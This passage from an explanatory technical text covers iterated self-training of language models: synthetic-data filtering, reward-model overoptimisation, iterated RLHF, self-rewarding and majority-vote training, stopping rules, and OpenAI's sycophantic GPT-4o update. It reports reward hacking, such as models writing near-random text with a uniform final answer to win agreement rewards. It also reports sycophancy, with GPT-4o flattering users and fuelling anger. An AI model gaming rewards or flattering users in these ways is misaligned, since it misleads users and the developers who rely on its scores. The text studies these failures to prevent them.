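p(y | x) · r(x, y)

If half of a model's programs are correct, a check that accepts every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones produces training data that are 83% correct. A check that accepts 95% of both kinds leaves the proportion at 50%.

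Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, found that a model reviewing its own work can drift towards the second case. They repeatedly fine-tuned SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter coding model, on 5,000 of its own programs per round. They kept every program in some runs, and in others they either filtered the programs with fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled, or let the current model judge its own output. They then tested other coding models to see whether the pattern held.

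Every method left the models below their starting scores. The clearest failure came when the model judged whether its own programs were acceptable. Its acceptance scores rose while the share of correct solutions fell. The fixed checks kept the code runnable and sometimes reduced the decline. But a program can compile and still give the wrong answer, so the experiment does not show how well a thorough test suite would have worked.

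Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, report steady improvement with a more selective method, KITE. In each round, they estimate which skills the model lacks from its pattern of right and wrong answers. The model then writes new questions on those skills, using a sampling rule that raises the chance of less probable tokens. They keep the questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. GPT-5 mini, a stronger outside model, checks the answers. They then retrain the original model on all the human and synthetic data so far.

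The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method in which the model writes new tasks from a few examples, without KITE's targeting or selection.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
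| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Self-Instruct did worse than human data alone for every model, even though it kept that data and had the same outside check on its answers. The choice of questions therefore mattered as well as the correctness of the answers. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose in all nine rounds, but by less each time.

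These gains don't show that a model can keep improving on its own. The outside checker is a stronger model, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that its corrections pass on some of its knowledge. The human-only runs also had fewer training examples, because they used only the initial dataset. A fairer comparison would add the same number of new human questions and have the same model check the answers.

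The study also found that training Llama-3-8B on ordinary synthetic data made it better at some kinds of arithmetic problem it already handled well, such as those about money, but worse at algebra and scheduling. An overall score can hide these losses. KITE is meant to reverse this pattern, but the researchers did not measure each skill again after using it.

### The cost of each safeguard

Keeping the original data is the best-supported protection against random error, but training every model on all the accumulated data takes much more compute. Over ten generations, it means training on 55 batches in total, compared with ten when each batch replaces the last. A developer can instead train each model on a fixed-size sample from the pool, but unless part of that sample is reserved for the original data, their share will fall to a tenth by the tenth generation. Keeping the original data also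 preserves their faults. These data can themselves be model-generated, as in TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote.

An outside check takes extra computing time because the developer must generate more text than the next model will use. It can also remove rare material. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, and it attempts equal numbers of each, about 95% of the solutions that pass a perfect filter will be to easy problems. The developer can correct this by setting a quota for hard problems, but each accepted hard solution takes about 20 attempts. A fixed check also misses any fault it does not test for, as the compiler did with programs that ran but were wrong.

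Limiting the number of rounds saves computing time but may give up later gains, like those KITE still made in its ninth round. It also offers little protection against early damage. A word that occurs once is most likely to disappear in the first generation, and the repeated seed ruined several models within three generations.

Record-keeping takes little effort if it starts with the first cycle. For each generated item, a developer can store the model and checkpoint that wrote it, the round, the prompt, the temperature, the seed and the version of the filter. If a checkpoint later proves faulty, the developer can find and remove its outputs, including those used to train later models. The records also show how many separate sources the data came from, which is useful because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on a few synthetic sources are more fragile than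 models trained on many.

Such records cover only the developer's own outputs. Text from the web usually has no label, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI developers share information about its origin. *SynthSentry* (2026) studies how to detect synthetic text in unlabelled collections and looks for a loss of rare content rather than a change in the average. A detector that mistakes unusual human writing for machine output would remove some of the rare material that the developer most needs to keep.

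## What each cycle is rewarded for

Each training cycle pushes the model towards responses that some judge scores highly. After a cycle or two, the model writes responses unlike any the judge has seen. A developer who repeats a stage must therefore decide whether to update the judge, and who or what should supply the new judgements.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score, but the quality that people would see often improves for a while and then declines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues call this pattern overoptimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

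To see how the error arises, suppose that the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is x(4 − x), so the best answer has 200 words. The current model writes answers of about 100 words, and near that length quality rises by two points per extra hundred words. A reward model that fits a straight line to those answers gives a score of 1 + 2x.

| Length of answer | Reward model's score | True quality |
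|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 150 words | 4 | 3.75 |
| 200 words | 5 | 4 |
| 300 words | 7 | 3 |
| 400 words | 9 | 0 |

The reward model is nearly right about the answers it was trained on but badly wrong about 400-word answers. This error could not be detected from its training data, because the old model almost never wrote answers that long.

Now suppose the developer collects new comparisons once answers reach 300 words. A line fitted only to these comparisons is 9 − 2x, which corrects the error at 400 words but gives an empty answer the highest score. A line fitted to both sets would be flat. To find the peak at 200 words, the reward model must be able to represent a curve and be trained on both sets.

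Real reward models make cruder mistakes too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. Its proposed remedy is to give the reward model information about the internal state of the model being trained, so that the reward model adapts during training.

### Retraining the reward model four times

Wolf and colleagues trace iterated RLHF, in which the developer retrains the reward model before each cycle, to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who attributed their reward model's poor calibration to a lack of high-scoring responses in its data. Wolf and colleagues then tested how well it works with a model of 410 million parameters. Each of their four iterations had the same steps:

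1. The latest model writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better response, standing in for a human. Its score is called the gold score.
3. The researchers train a new, much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, on the new comparisons and sometimes on older ones.
4. They use this reward model alone or combine it with those from earlier iterations.
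5. They choose starting weights for the main model and train it for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Nearly every setting used eight random seeds, and one used four. The model was scored on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps.

| Choice | Options | Result after four iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | All rounds pooled, an equal sample from each round, or the newest only | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly beat the newest only |
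| Reward model | The newest, the average score of all, the lowest score of all, or averaged weights | Similar with 70 million parameters, while 160 million helped the average and the lowest score most |
| Starting weights | The original model, a blend, or the latest model | The original was most reliable, and the latest could not recover from early damage |

Wolf and colleagues report exact scores mainly in graphs, but they describe the largest effect in words. In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the model's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Responses had at most 256 tokens, so at that distance the model gave its own tokens, on average, at least twice the probability that the original did. By the fourth iteration, scores at that distance stayed above zero with all three ways of handling the comparisons,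 provided that each cycle started from the original model. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

Gains shrank after three iterations for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four iterations in every setting. Average scores did not show all of this overoptimisation. The researchers compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models, and found that the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every iteration.

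Pooling has an advantage partly because the fourth reward model trains on about four times as many comparisons as the first. But the runs that used only the newest comparisons also improved, with no extra data per reward model, so judging the current model's responses does help. The experiment didn't include a control run of a single cycle with 4,000 comparisons from the original model, so we can't tell how much of the gain a larger first collection would have brought.

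The KL penalty was also very weak. At a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. A developer who used a stronger penalty might see less overoptimisation in the first cycle and so gain less from retraining.

### Recovering from a bad cycle

Starting each cycle from the latest model gave the worst results. The model overoptimised again in the second iteration, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become so uniform that they left little variety for further training to use. These runs drew their comparisons equally from all rounds. The same sampling worked well when each cycle started from the original model, but the better feedback did not repair a model that was already damaged.

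The blended start is a weighted average of the previous cycle's starting and final weights. Its results improved steadily on average, but it could not recover the seeds with the most severe overoptimisation. It did much better with the larger reward model, which Wolf and colleagues suggest caused less damage in the first place. They expect blending might eventually match a full reset, but four iterations were too few to show this.

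The result agrees with the continual DPO experiments, where carrying over the latest weights let planted traits grow. As in those experiments, the blended runs moved the reference model along with the starting weights. A full reset was safer, but it leaves each cycle only its own 6,000 steps to improve.

No theorem guarantees that the rounds will converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a language model against it and then retraining the reward model on the resulting responses leaves the reward model unchanged. Known proofs that retraining converges to a stable reward model require that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different response score highest.

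### What a simulated judge leaves out

The 7-billion-parameter judge makes the experiment affordable and repeatable, but its gold score is also the measure of success. If the trained model exploited a weakness in the judge, the score would rise and the researchers would count the result as an improvement.

Human labellers also disagree with one another. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75%, and imitate this by reversing a quarter of the simulated judge's choices. Wolf and colleagues describe no such step. Because the reversals are random, the simulation still leaves out tastes that most labellers share, such as a liking for confident or agreeable answers. A fixed judge model also cannot show how labellers' standards shift over months, or whether a more capable model learns to persuade them.

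Coste and colleagues found a stronger benefit from combining reward models. They trained five on identical data, varying only the random seed, and used the lowest of the five scores. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, this prevented overoptimisation without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably. Wolf and colleagues instead combined reward models from different rounds, so some had not been trained on responses like the latest ones. A developer could combine the two ideas by training several reward models on the pooled data in each round, though neither study tried this.

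### When retraining reinforces the error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make things worse, because the model's responses become the reward model's next training data. In the simplest version of their theory, each response has a true quality U. If the reward model gives the response a score of r and then takes one training step on it with learning rate η, the score changes by about

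−η · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's weights. An overrated response, with r above U, will score lower after the next retraining. A method that accounted for the next retraining would include this loss immediately. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves it out and pushes the language model towards overrated responses. According to the researchers, the feedback on those responses then reinforces the reward model's errors. They call this failure alignment collapse.

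In their simulation, the policy first moved towards the best action and later drifted away from it. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples. Each iteration added five new ones, so every sample was dropped after ten iterations. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, like the straight line in the example about length. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the comparisons and using a larger reward model both helped.

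The test on a language model is less informative. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, with and without their correction, then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The most practical version of the correction won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. Another version won 440 and lost 256, but it used the simulated human judge to choose responses, which a developer can't do cheaply with real people. These results show that the correction helped, but not that the uncorrected model got worse from round to round. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the last layer of the reward model, which may have made errors more likely.

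### Four sources of feedback

Many developers have alternatives to collecting new human comparisons for every cycle, but each source has its own typical error.

| Source | Where it is most useful | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human comparisons | Open-ended answers, tone and helpfulness | Tastes that labellers share |
| The model's own judgement | Large numbers of unlabelled prompts | Treating confidence as correctness |
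| A program that checks answers | Mathematics, code and puzzles | Anything the program does not test |
| Ratings from users | Problems that appear in real use | Few raters, and a bias towards answers that please at once |

Human comparisons are the slowest and most expensive data to collect, and pooling them makes the reward model more expensive to train with every round. They are also the only source in the table in which people directly judge which of two answers is better, so they are hard to replace for qualities such as tact, which a program can't check against a correct answer.

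### Models that judge themselves

Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model writes several responses, scores them itself, and is trained with DPO to prefer the ones it scored highest. The improved model then writes and scores the responses in the next round. Early studies reported gains over a few rounds. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges each step of a solution, and both mathematical ability and judging ability rose from the first model in the series to the fourth.

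One early weakness was that good and bad responses became too alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DRIFT* that the rejected responses improve along with the preferred ones, leaving DPO less contrast to learn from.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of why the process can be stable. They simplify the judge by making the reward for a response the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With the current model as the reference, the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty then gives

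π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1 + 1/β)

Each round raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them. This multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 1 + 1/β, the same growth factor as in the theory of continual DPO. When β is 1, the log-odds double each round, so a slight preference soon becomes near-certainty.

| Rounds | Favoured answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
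| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% |

Fu and colleagues prove that the harm from low initial confidence fades exponentially over the rounds. But the calculation is the same whether the model's favoured answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, three rounds take the model from being wrong 60% of the time to 96%. The theory explains why outputs become consistent, but a developer needs separate evidence that they improve.

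In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those that reached the most common answer earned the reward. On two of three training sets, this matched the peak accuracy of training with the correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy on unseen tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as training continued. The peak was 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers.

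During the collapse, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement between its attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another example, in which a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

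*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across a range of methods that reward agreement or confidence. The timing of the collapse depended more on whether the original model's confidence matched its correctness than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong. The study leaves out models that grade open-ended answers in words, so the evidence about long runs comes mostly from problems with a definite answer.

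### Why some wrong rewards do little harm

Majority votes are often wrong, which makes their early success surprising. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this success by looking at a whole batch of problems. All the problems share the same weights, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own contribution causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels do serious damage only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

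Random marking errors can weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but each mark has a probability ε of being reversed. A correct answer then earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With 30% of marks reversed, the average training signal is 40% as strong but still favours correct answers.

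Wilson and colleagues confirmed that reversing up to 30% of marks at random preserved the direction of the update. They then reversed the same share by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. This destroyed the direction, because the marks now favoured shorter answers on every problem. Learned reward models also fell short, since they tend to favour the same kind of response on every prompt. A reward model can therefore do more harm than a majority vote even if it is right more often.

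In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. In the main model's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

This is consistent with the later collapses. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned in the starting model and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapse on DAPO. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors no longer cancel. Even in their runs, training with correct answers gave better final results.

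### Checking answers from outside the model

On DAPO, the run trained with correct answers kept improving gradually after the majority-vote run had peaked. He and colleagues also report early evidence that a model can improve without collapsing when it checks its own answers in domains where checking is easier than solving. *RLSR* (2025) found that a model judging its own answers to number puzzles and integrals could come close to the results of formal verification. The paper still lists reward hacking as a problem, meaning that a model earns reward without doing the task properly.

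Programs can supply only part of the reward for a general assistant, because they cannot check whether advice is kind or honest. They can still help a developer who uses another source of reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small held-out set of problems with known answers to detect when performance peaks in a self-rewarded run.

### Learning from users

User ratings show how a model performs on the questions people actually ask, but Wang, Li and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and note that those who do often have extreme opinions. Complaints within conversations are more common. GPT-4 labelled about 12% of 88,920 conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

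DRIFT uses the response that a user complained about as the rejected one. The latest model writes the preferred response after it is given the complaint and an instruction to improve. With a 14-billion-parameter model and all the complaints, the score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 55.1 to 57.3 after one round and 58.3 after two. The win rate on another test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 36.7% to 48.6% after one round, then fell to 45.3% after two.

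No one checks that the new response is better before the model trains on it. As in the DPO experiments with planted traits, the newest answer is always preferred, so training rewards any habit of the latest model along with the correction. Two rounds of general helpfulness tests are too few to show whether such a habit would grow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involving user ratings in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which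 took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

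Giving more weight to a useful signal, such as user ratings, can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than an agreeable one on the main signal but 1.5 points lower in user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.5. If they make up 50%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.25. These weights are invented, since OpenAI's account does not include the real ones.

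The company's tests missed the change for different reasons:

- Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive trial.

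The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had used as a reward. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in the trial.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

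The GPT-4o case concerns a single update, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that sycophancy builds up over repeated training. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model in less than a year, but it gives no sycophancy scores for them, so we can't tell whether the trait had been growing. The company also describes each update as new post-training that starts from a pretrained base model, which suggests that faults need not carry over through the post-trained weights. They could still carry over through example responses, some of which existing models write, or through a reward that the company reuses.

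## How long a cycle runs and when to stop

Even when a program checks every answer, a model can improve early in a cycle and be worse by the end. A developer therefore has to decide how many steps to train for and which checkpoint to start the next cycle from. The usual measure of progress is a poor guide to both decisions, because it can keep rising while the model loses the variety that later training depends on.

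### A rise and fall within one run

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In a single run of 200 steps, first-try success (the share of single attempts that pass) rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero. Because the problems came from the same collection throughout, Lin attributes the fall to the model's answers becoming less varied, not to a change of task.

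Lin then chained ten cycles of 20 steps each. In the plain version, every cycle starts from the final checkpoint of the one before. Three remedies act at different points in the chain:

- **Memory between cycles.** After each cycle, a rule compares the final score with the best one. It carries the best checkpoint forward and, after a large fall, shortens the next cycle.
- **Early stopping.** The best checkpoint goes forward here too. If it came at step 9, the next cycle gets 12 steps, three more than that. The limit is always between 8 and 20 steps.
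- **A different update.** Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces REINFORCE and scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem.

The table gives first-try success at the end of the tenth cycle, with 95% intervals for the larger model.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | Runs | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, plain | 11.8% (5.2 to 18.3) | 5 | 4.9% |
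| REINFORCE with memory | 13.8% (2.8 to 27.3) | 5 | 9.5% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% (14.1 to 28.0) | 3 | 8.2% |
| GRPO, plain | 20.7% (15.7 to 25.1) | 5 | 6.8% |
| GRPO with memory | 20.4% (10.9 to 28.6) | 5 | 4.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% (0.0 to 28.1) | 3 | not tested |

In the larger model, early stopping and GRPO each scored nearly twice as high as the plain method, and early stopping used about 55% of the computing time. In the smaller model, memory did best. It beat the plain method in four of five matched runs, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.4 to 8.9 points.

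These are small samples. After three runs, memory seemed to add 14 points in the larger model, but after two more the advantage fell to 2. The early-stopping result also comes from three runs. The paper has one author, who works at Meta, and its reference list still contains reminders to fill in missing names. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the ranking.

It's also unclear whether the training helped. On a separate set of Python problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25%, more than any method in the table. After five plain cycles, it scored 12.3% on that set but 41.5% on another, for which Lin gives no untrained score.

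### Why a check at the end came too late

In the plain runs, about 78% of the drop from a cycle's best score to its final score happened in a single step, usually around step 17 of 20. The memory rule needs the final score, so it can act only after step 20. It can then restore an earlier checkpoint, but it can't prevent the drop, and the score may drop again in the next cycle.

The early-stopping rule also can't respond to the current cycle, because it sets the cycle's length from the previous cycle's peak. This works only if peaks come at similar times. Lin also simulated a rule that reacts during a cycle, stopping after three consecutive declines of more than two points each. On the recorded plain runs it reached 34.2%, but that is the best score seen before stopping, and no model was trained this way.

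Scores fell about as much within each cycle under GRPO as under REINFORCE. The average drop was 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE, and 38% of cycles lost more than 20 points, compared with 36%. GRPO's advantage was that final scores held at about 20% from cycle to cycle instead of drifting down. A likely reason is that comparing answers within a group makes each update less noisy, while the reward still favours the same narrow patterns. Adding early stopping improved two of three GRPO runs, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third run ended its eighth and ninth cycles at 33% to 34% and its tenth at zero.

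Some of these falls may be partly noise. According to the paper's appendix, the score at each step is the share of 16 attempts that pass on one randomly drawn problem. Over 20 such steps, a model with a constant success rate of 20% would have a best score of about 40% by luck, so it would appear to fall by 20 points, as much as the measured falls. A hard problem drawn after an easy one would also look like a sudden collapse. In a separate test with 50-step cycles, the plain run ended its first cycle at 6% and began its second at 63%, although the second cycle started from the first cycle's checkpoint.

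Other scores, such as 64.8%, can't come from 16 attempts, so the appendix may not describe every measurement. The same doubt applies to a test of which checkpoint to restart from. A new 20-step cycle ended at 81% when it started from the step 50 checkpoint and at 0% from the step 150 checkpoint. The two cycles' average scores were much closer, at 27% and 24%.

A KL penalty did not prevent low final scores. With a coefficient of 0.05, three 50-step cycles ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that in each new cycle, the penalty kept the model close to a reference model that the previous cycle had already damaged.

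### How the score can rise while variety falls

First-try success is also called pass@1. Success in many tries, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and training makes the model more certain of whatever it usually answers.

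| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First try, before training | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| First try, after training | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Eight tries, before training | 99.9% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Eight tries, after training | 100% | 14.9% | 57.5% |

First-try success rises by 10 points, but success within eight tries falls by 34 points. This drop matters most if another cycle follows, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model writes one. With 16 attempts at a hard problem, the model would find at least one correct answer 97% of the time before this training and 28% after it.

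In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) named this pattern self-improvement reversal. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and code. After an initial round of SFT, each model wrote 50 answers per problem. It then trained on its correct answers with SFT, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with DPO, or alternated between the two methods.

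Wu and colleagues found that first-try success generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. Llama-2-7B gained the most, rising 12.3 points to 53.9% on school mathematics. But as the scores rose, the answers became less varied. Repeated SFT and the alternating method made models worse at problems unlike the training data, whereas repeated DPO made them better. All three methods shifted the models' strengths towards easier problems. Because Wu and colleagues checked every answer against a known solution, wrong rewards can't explain the narrowing.

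A follow-up, *Reversal Is Structural*, maps mathematics problems to the concepts they require and argues that the loss of breadth is systematic, not a statistical accident.

### Keeping alternatives available

Training on majority votes can narrow a model further. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, without showing it the solutions. One version rewarded answers only for agreeing with the majority. In another, called EVOL-RL, answers that agreed with the majority earned between 0.5 and 1, and the others earned between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers with more unusual reasoning earned more, but a majority answer always earned more than a minority one.

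| Training | MATH, first try | MATH, 16 tries | AIME 2025, first try | AIME 2025, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 89.6% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 79.3% | 83.2% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8% | 93.8% | 16.1% | 41.9% |

The models had trained on the MATH problems in this table but had not seen the AIME ones. On MATH, the two versions scored almost the same with one try but were 10.6 points apart with 16. The novelty reward accounts for only part of that gap. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the limit on how fast rare, high-scoring answers can become more likely. With those two changes but no novelty reward, the model scored 88.7% with 16 tries.

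In the most extreme case, Zhou and colleagues trained the model by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 alone. Its first-try score on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but its score in 16 tries fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two scores match like this when a model solves five of the problems every time and never solves the other 25. A developer who tracked only the first-try score would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in the 16-try score.

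The number of problems affects how long such training can safely run. He and colleagues found that small datasets avoid collapse, and Ding (2026) offers an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In a large set, a shift that starts on a few problems can spread to the rest through the shared weights. In simulations, collapse appeared suddenly above a critical number of problems, and in a small language model it grew with training set size. A pilot run on a few problems could therefore suggest a cycle length too long for the full set.

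A checker with consistent errors also limits how long a cycle can run. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that longer training doesn't reliably overcome such errors. Using a fully correct checker at one step in ten mostly restored progress when the errors had only made it level off, but when they caused collapse, the correct checker had to run at every second step to prevent it. If a correct checker is too expensive to use that often, the developer has to stop early.

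### When a new round adds nothing new

A model that trains on its own problems and answers may eventually produce only material that it has already learned. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure of this called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small separate model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's text. They then compare its average prediction error per token on the next round's text with its error on the text it was trained on:

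C(t) = error on round t − error on round t − 1

If the small model has an error of 1.50 on the old text and 1.80 on the new, the gain is 0.30. Training stops when the gain stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row. If 0.30 is the first gain, the threshold is 0.03, so with later gains of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, training would stop after the 0.01 round.

For a small model that fitted the previous round exactly, the error on old text would be that text's entropy, H. The error on new text would be the new text's entropy plus its KL divergence from the old. Subtracting one from the other gives

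C(t) = KL( p(t) ‖ p(t − 1) ) + H( p(t) ) − H( p(t − 1) )

where p(t) is the distribution of text in round t. The gain can therefore be near zero even if the text has changed, because a fall in entropy can cancel the divergence. It can also be high for worthless text. A model that began to write nearly random words, as in the majority-vote collapse that Shafayat and colleagues described, would register a large gain. The measure detects novelty, so a developer still needs a test of correctness.

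Wang and colleagues ran a basic version of this kind of training for 15 rounds and checked the model's answers against known solutions. They tested checkpoints on the same 500 unseen problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Round | First try | Eight tries | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
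| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is better evidence of a real rise and fall than Lin's step-by-step scores, because the problems stayed the same. The number of distinct correct methods started to drop one round before accuracy did, though only slightly at first. The information gain reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak. Four common warning signs, including the entropy of the model's outputs and the spread of its rewards, fluctuated without signalling the decline.

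The researchers then compared stopping rules on six training methods. The final checkpoints averaged 39.0%, and the best checkpoints, chosen with hindsight, averaged 47.2%. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems failed to improve for two rounds gave 47.0%, and stopping on low information gain gave 46.3%. Held-out accuracy is therefore the slightly better guide for a developer who has a set of problems with trusted answers. Information gain can be measured without answers and would have ended training about three rounds sooner on average.

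The gain has to be updated when the task changes. When training switched from mathematics to code but the small model was still fitted to mathematics, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked. Refitting the small model on the first round of code moved the alarm to one round before the peak.

### A procedure for one cycle

The measurements in these studies suggest a routine that a developer can set up before the first step.

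1. **Fix the test.** Set aside several hundred problems with trusted answers, sort them by difficulty and score the starting checkpoint on them. Use the same problems throughout, so that a lucky draw can't look like progress.
2. **Log behaviour at every step.** Record the reward, the response length, the entropy and the KL divergence from both the cycle's starting model and the original model. Record how often all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, since those problems give GRPO nothing to learn from. For agents, also record the number of turns per task.
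3. **Test at regular intervals.** Measure success on the first try and in 8 or 16 tries, separately for easy and hard problems, and count the distinct correct methods.
4. **Save at every test and at every alarm.** *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes agent training runs in which behaviour changed about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening, for example by lowering the learning rate, once the number of turns passes about 1.5 times its usual level. That threshold is a rule of thumb. Keep the last checkpoint from before the alarm as well, because the newest one may already be damaged.
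5. **Stop when progress stops.** End the cycle after two tests in a row without a gain in first-try success, or sooner if success in many tries falls clearly below its starting level. Set a maximum number of steps in advance as well.

The checkpoint to carry forward depends on what comes next. Suppose that a cycle gives these invented scores:

| Step | First try | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 85% |
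| 20 | 52% | 87% |
| 40 | 58% | 86% |
| 60 | 62% | 78% |
| 80 | 57% | 70% |

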